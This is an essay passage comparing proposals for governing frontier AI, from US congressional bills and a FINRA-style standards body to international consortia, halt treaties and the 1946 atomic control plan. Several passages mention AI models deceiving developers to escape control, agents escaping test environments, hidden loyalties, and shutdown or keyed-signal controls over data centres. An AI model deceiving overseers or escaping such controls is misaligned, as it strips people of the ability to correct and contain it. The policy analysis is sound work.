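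Much of the argument has been about how far federal law should override state AI laws. FRONTIER grew out of a draft of nearly 300 pages called the Great American AI Act. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called that draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. The draft was also narrower than those laws in at least one respect, because its definition of a safety incident left out cases where a model deceives its developer to escape control (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). The July version of FRONTIER would have overridden only new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill.

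By early December there were three main proposals, according to the newsletter Transformer: a revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. None is law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. FRONTIER contains no binding federal safety standards. MONITOR would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. SAFE AI would put government evaluators inside the companies, make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm others, and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of SAFE AI's provisions would take 18 months to begin.

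Approval before release does little about a model that a company keeps for its own research, and exclusive access would begin with such a model. Evaluators inside the company could see the model, and with access to its weights and training data they could also look for hidden loyalties. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (September 2026) called truly independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions he had heard.

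All three proposals assume that the government would inspect AI projects it doesn't run. If it merged the companies into its own project, the Commerce Department's evaluators and the project's managers would both answer to the president. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict of interest when it judged the safety of the nuclear industry it was trying to build.

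## What could be done instead of a single national project?

The American government already has a lot of power over private AI developers without owning any part of them, but in June 2026 it had no agreed way to decide when to use that power. That month, an export-control order froze sales of Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established rules to follow, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, agreed to offer GPT-5.6 at first only to partners the government had vetted.

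### A common standards body

In July, Hassabis proposed an alternative in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, where he wrote that AGI was probably "only a few short years away". He wants a standards body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under a government agency's supervision. Companies would still own their models and would pay for the body, but independent experts would hold most of the seats on its board. At first, companies would volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for deception and for dangerous skills in hacking and biology. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could offer it in the United States, even if it was foreign or open-weight. The body could also coordinate a slowdown.

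A delay hurts a company much less if its competitors have to wait too. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in November lasted eight days. If Anthropic alone had held its model back for 30 days of tests, it would have released it 22 days after OpenAI's, but if both had waited that long, Anthropic would still have been first. While testing is voluntary, a company that takes part can lose customers to one that doesn't, so the voluntary stage should be short.

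Peers reports in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support* that Sam Altman and Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, both praised the idea. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all want outside testing before release and an American-led body with international reach. They disagree about who should have the final say. Amodei would prefer a government agency like the one that certifies aircraft. That seems safer, because a body that depends on the industry for its money and much of its expertise could become too friendly with it. The regulator proposed in the three bills in Congress could supervise Hassabis's body.

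The plan has two gaps. Like the approval rule in the MONITOR Act, it would miss models that companies keep for their own research. Also, a ban on selling a foreign open-weight model doesn't stop anyone from downloading it.

### Companies that the whole world can own

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) would also leave AGI to companies, but would let people and governments everywhere buy shares in them. In his main example, a single American company called AGI Corp sells shares to private investors, pension funds and foreign governments, including rivals of the United States, perhaps with a 20% limit for any one country. The American government could still block a product or halt development until the company met safety standards, but would promise not to nationalise the company or force foreign shareholders to sell.

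Bostrom suggests ways to make this promise harder to break. The company could put some of its data centres abroad, or build data centres that run only while enough countries keep sending a coded signal. If nine countries had keys and the data centres needed signals from four of them, any six countries could shut the data centres down by withholding their signals. A government with soldiers at the data centres might find a way to bypass this control, but doing so would take time and other countries would notice.

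Influential people in many countries would lose money if someone seized or sabotaged the company. Bostrom hopes this would protect the company and make rivals less resentful. He admits that owning shares would not currently persuade America's rivals to give up their own projects, though it might make those projects less urgent.

He also argues that worldwide share ownership is fairer than a national project, which would exclude the 95.8% of people who live outside the United States. He compares the two with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. If all Americans had equal stakes in a national project and nobody else had any, the coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership, which is only a little more equal.

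Control could be much less equal than ownership. Bostrom's example includes ordinary shares with one vote each and special shares with 1,000 votes each, some of which go to founders. If founders held 1% of the company in special shares and everyone else held ordinary shares, the founders would have 91% of the votes (1,000 ÷ 1,099). Bostrom says the numbers are illustrative and that votes should ideally be spread widely too. But a few people already hold controlling stakes in Alphabet and Meta and have little reason to give them up.

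Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one AGI company or several. If there were several, his model would be close to the present situation, so it would be easy to adopt, but the race would continue. If there were one, the government would help it buy or hold back its competitors, giving it much of the power of a national project. He also expects ordinary regulation to be too slow if AI improves very quickly, so officials might have to work inside the company. The company would then differ from a national project mainly in who received the profits and who could sue.

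### A government project for safety

In *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), Samuel Hammond proposed that the government compel OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to work together on safety under officials from the Department of Energy or another civilian agency. The companies would continue their ordinary business, and outside scientists would get access to large models to study how they work.

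He sorted AI research into three colour-coded levels, like the safety levels of biology laboratories. Companies could freely do "green" work, such as building products on existing models. For "orange" work on somewhat stronger models, they would have to disclose their plans in confidence, accept audits and keep the weights private. They could do "red" work, including the largest training runs, only in government-owned data centres. The disclosure rules would apply to every AI company under American jurisdiction, but not to foreign ones.

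Despite its title, the proposal goes well beyond safety research. Hammond wanted the government to train models far more powerful than companies could afford, including some that might be dangerous, to learn years in advance what was coming. He accepted that this might produce a superintelligence, and preferred to find out under controlled conditions. His plan depends on those controls working. AI agents have already escaped from test environments that were supposed to be secure, though Hammond's data centres would have no connection to outside networks.

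This part of the plan has also become much more expensive. In 2023 Hammond thought several billion dollars would be enough, and pointed out that the Manhattan Project had cost $24 billion, adjusted for inflation. Four technology companies planned to spend 27 times the Manhattan Project's cost in 2026.

The government could still afford the safety research. It could pay for outside researchers' compute, test the companies' models and train small models to misbehave. Hammond thought training models to misbehave was too risky for a private company. A project limited to this work would give other countries little reason to worry, but it would need a legal right to examine the companies' best models.

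### A consortium like Intelsat

In 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries founded Intelsat to own a worldwide network of communications satellites. The Americans had the technology to build it alone. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), they chose to share it partly to win friends in the Cold War and partly to prevent a monopoly by the telephone company AT&T. Members provided the capital, earned a return on it, and voted in proportion to their use of the system.

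The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5%. It could block any decision, but it could not make every decision alone, because fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% from other members. The founders reached agreement two years after Congress passed the law that started the process. They were quick partly because the first agreement was temporary. The permanent agreement took effect in 1973 and limited the American share to 40%.

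Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) drafts a treaty based on this history. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the chip industry. They would ban frontier training outside the project and hire one or more existing companies to build AGI, with training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen.

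The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to win any ordinary vote alone. Major decisions, such as what aims to give the AI or whether to release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders, so any four founders could block one. Half of the data centres would be in the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut the centres down.

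Non-members that stopped training frontier models would get cheap access to the AI, a share of the equity, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Those that continued would lose all AI-related trade with members. China could join, but not as a founder, and the plan leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make China more likely to join.

In an earlier analysis, Forethought opposed a single Western project mainly because it would concentrate power. Sharing votes and switches among the founders would guard against that better than a rule that a president could change. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted weights. This protection is limited because someone has to decrypt a model before it can run, and a government that controlled the building might be able to copy it then.

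The consortium does less about China. Its larger training runs are meant to put it decisively ahead, which is probably when a rival has most reason to attack, judging by Katzke and Futerman's argument. To avoid the trade penalties, China would have to stop training frontier models in return for a small stake in a US-controlled project. The Soviet Union declined to join Intelsat and launched its own system in 1971. That system stayed small and did no harm, but a rival AGI project might be harmful.

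Forethought acknowledges other differences. Armed forces built their own satellite systems, whereas the same AGI could serve both civilian and military purposes. Governments controlled the rockets in the 1960s, but companies own almost all of today's AI chips. On the other hand, America's allies have more bargaining power now because the United States can't make the most advanced chips without Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories.

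### One laboratory for the world

In a "CERN for AI", many governments would jointly pay for, own and run a laboratory that builds advanced AI. Bostrom thinks it would be fairer than a Manhattan Project of AI and more acceptable to the great powers. But it would share several of the national project's disadvantages, such as the need for enormous public funding and for a new organisation that might be slow to set up. Secrets would also be harder to keep. CERN can employ physicists from all over the world because it has little worth stealing, but intelligence agencies would try to steal an AGI laboratory's model weights.

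Such a laboratory would add one more competitor without stopping anyone else from building AGI. In one of the 2026 race models, however, a cautious public competitor can make private companies slow down.

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose a single institution with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. Member countries would forbid anyone but the consortium to train a model with more than about 10²⁴ operations, and would have cloud companies block larger runs. Every country could join by treaty and share the benefits, but only carefully vetted scientists would see the most sensitive research. Countries that refused to join would lose access to advanced chips, chip designs and chipmaking machines.

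MAGIC would start with models about as capable as existing ones and try to prove them safe before building anything stronger. If it couldn't, it would stop and wait for new discoveries. *Taking control* (2023) makes MAGIC part of a wider plan that includes a worldwide limit on compute, and says the limit would free MAGIC from a dangerous race.

A monopoly could take its time if nobody evaded the ban, but it would have no outside laboratory to catch its mistakes. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that several research groups would probably make faster progress on safety than one, and suggest that MAGIC could be a network of fewer than ten laboratories. They don't consider whether governments would agree to any part of the proposal. The limit they chose in 2023 is about a twentieth of the compute used to train GPT-4, so a government that adopted it today would outlaw every leading company's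 next frontier model.

### Stopping instead

Countries could also agree by treaty to stop the race, without putting any project in charge of building superintelligence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The two countries would be the first members of its executive council and could add others. Companies could keep and continue selling their existing models.

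The treaty would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so nobody could legally train a model like it again, but people could still use R1 itself.

Inspectors would track new chips from the factory and search for existing ones. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored building. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If 16 of them ran at 40% of full speed, they would take

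10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 156 million seconds,

or about five years, to reach the banned level. They would reach 10²² operations in 18 days, so the chip limit would do much more to prevent large secret runs than medium-sized ones.

A limit on compute alone would gradually stop working as algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, after three years a legal training run could do what would have taken 27 times as much compute at the start. The treaty would therefore also ban research into better general AI methods, and countries would check on researchers through interviews, whistleblowers and spying. Scher and colleagues dislike this but see no way to avoid it. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research.

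Countries outside the treaty would lose access to chips and the machines that make them. If one of them tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the project. This would resemble deterrence by sabotage, except that most of the world would have agreed on the rule beforehand.

Scher and colleagues admit that the halt would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead, hurt financial markets and create surveillance powers that a government could abuse. They also say the political will for it does not yet exist. They still favor the halt because they think even a 10% chance of human extinction is intolerable. Someone who puts the chance at 0.1%, or doubts that a long pause would solve alignment, could reasonably reject the halt.

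The American bill closest to this idea is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. Reason, a libertarian magazine, reported in November that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine objected that the bill would criminalize today's AI. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

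An American law can't bind Chinese companies. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, which fits the current gap between the two countries' models. The bill would therefore do the most good as the American half of an agreement with China.

### The test of 1946

The United States once officially offered to put its most powerful weapon, the atomic bomb, under international control. In March 1946, experts led by Robert Oppenheimer wrote a plan, known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, for a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes the plan and how it failed.

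The experts didn't think inspections would be enough if countries kept their own dangerous facilities. They proposed a United Nations authority that would own the world's uranium and run every mine, refinery and plant that could help make a bomb. Countries could still run power stations. The authority would spread its plants among countries, so that none would have a great advantage if the system broke down. The United States would hand over its facilities and bombs in stages. MAGIC closely follows this plan.

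President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan. Baruch toughened it by adding swift punishment for violators, which no country could use its Security Council veto to escape. He also wanted a survey of Soviet uranium as a first step, while the Americans kept making bombs. On 14 June 1946 he told the United Nations that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005).

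Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, made a counter-offer. Every country would promise not to make atomic bombs, and the United States would destroy its own within three months. Each country would punish its own violators, and the veto would remain. Neither side could accept the other's order of events. Under Gromyko's plan the United States would have disarmed before it knew whether the Soviet Union was cheating, and under Baruch's the Soviet Union would have revealed its secrets while the United States still had the bomb. In December ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was in effect a veto.

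Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan would have failed even if some of the obstacles had been removed. Stalin was determined to have a bomb and did not want foreign inspectors in his country. Many American officials valued their monopoly and expected it to last many years. Quarrels over Europe and Iran had destroyed trust, and by mid-1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda. Better diplomacy would probably not have saved the plan.

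Who goes first would be less of a problem for AI. In 1946 the United States had the bomb and the Soviet Union didn't, whereas the United States and China both have advanced models and could stop on the same day. They might still disagree about whether that was fair. Americans would complain about losing their lead in models, while China would be locking in a sevenfold disadvantage in chips.

Inspection would probably be harder. Anyone who can confirm that a data centre isn't training a forbidden model also learns things that would help a thief or a saboteur. Chips that report how their owners use them might reduce this problem, but Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need physical access at first. Zaidi and Dafoe add that a country can detect nuclear tests from a distance and control nuclear supplies without disturbing much of its economy, neither of which is true of AI.

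A treaty on AI would face some new obstacles. Governments owned nuclear technology in 1946, but an AI treaty would have to override rich companies with millions of customers. No AI disaster has shown everyone the danger, as Hiroshima did for nuclear weapons. A country that can survive a nuclear attack and strike back gains little from more warheads, whereas more capable AI might always be useful.

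China's intentions are the most important unknown, though its government shows few signs of racing to AGI. Zaidi and Dafoe thought in 2021 that the great powers' interests were less opposed than in 1946, and that the powers knew more about each other. But the United States began broadly restricting China's chip supply in 2022.

Supporters of a treaty can also take some encouragement from the history. An idea that would have seemed absurd in 1944 was official American policy within a year of Hiroshima. Zaidi and Dafoe think such ideas are taken seriously when a technology is spectacularly disruptive and ordinary politics seems to have failed. In 1946 the opportunity lasted less than a year, and even Intelsat took two years to negotiate. This is why Forethought, like Scher and colleagues, wants detailed plans drawn up in advance.

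### How the alternatives compare

The table compares each arrangement with a single national project. "Speed" means how soon the arrangement could start work. Entries marked with an asterisk are mainly judgements, and the others follow from a proposal's own rules or from evidence.

| Arrangement | Accident risk | Concentration of power | Reaction of rivals | Speed | Political feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
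| Single national project | Less domestic racing, but fewer outside checks | High: one project close to the president | Fear, theft and perhaps sabotage* | A year or more to merge companies* | Low to medium: a commission asked for one, but nobody has started it* |
| Standards body | Lower if it can enforce a common pace, otherwise similar* | Lower: several owners | Milder: no new bid for dominance* | Months, on Hassabis's timetable | High: leading company heads support it |
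| Open Global Investment, several companies | Similar: companies still race* | Lower, unless founders keep most votes* | Slightly milder: rivals can own shares* | Fast: uses existing company law | Medium: companies may like it, but Chinese shareholders would be controversial* |
| Safety research only | Lower if it can study the best models* | Lower: companies keep their models | Mild: little to fear* | One or two years for secure laboratories* | Medium to high: cheap, but needs access to models* |
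| Intelsat-style consortium | Similar: a longer lead but slower decisions* | Lower: four founders can block major decisions | Allies reassured, China perhaps alarmed* | About two years, if it matches Intelsat | Low: the US would have to share control* |
| CERN for AI, without a ban | Unclear: one more competitor, though a cautious one* | Lower: many governments share control | Milder if they can join* | Slow: needs a treaty, money and staff | Low to medium: easiest among allies* |
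| MAGIC | Lower if nobody cheats* | High, though many countries share control* | Good if the US and China both join, hostile otherwise* | Slow: needs a treaty and a new laboratory | Very low: both would have to close their own projects* |
| Halt treaty | Lowest while it holds* | Lower for AI, but more state surveillance* | Good if inspections work* | Slow, though countries could start with small steps | Very low: its authors see no political will yet |
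| American ban alone | Lower for about six months, then depends on others | Lower in the US* | China can carry on and catch up | Fast once it is law* | Low: needs Congress and the president* |

The standards body's entry for accident risk depends heavily on its power to slow companies down. In Gan's model, three laboratories under a strict common rule are as careful as a monopoly, but a body that only tests finished models would not set a common pace for them.

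Governments could combine several of these arrangements. The same inspectors could test companies' models now and enforce an international limit on training later, and a safety project could develop the tests for both. A merger would be harder to undo than the others, because the companies could not take back the secrets their researchers had shared or divide up a model they had trained together.
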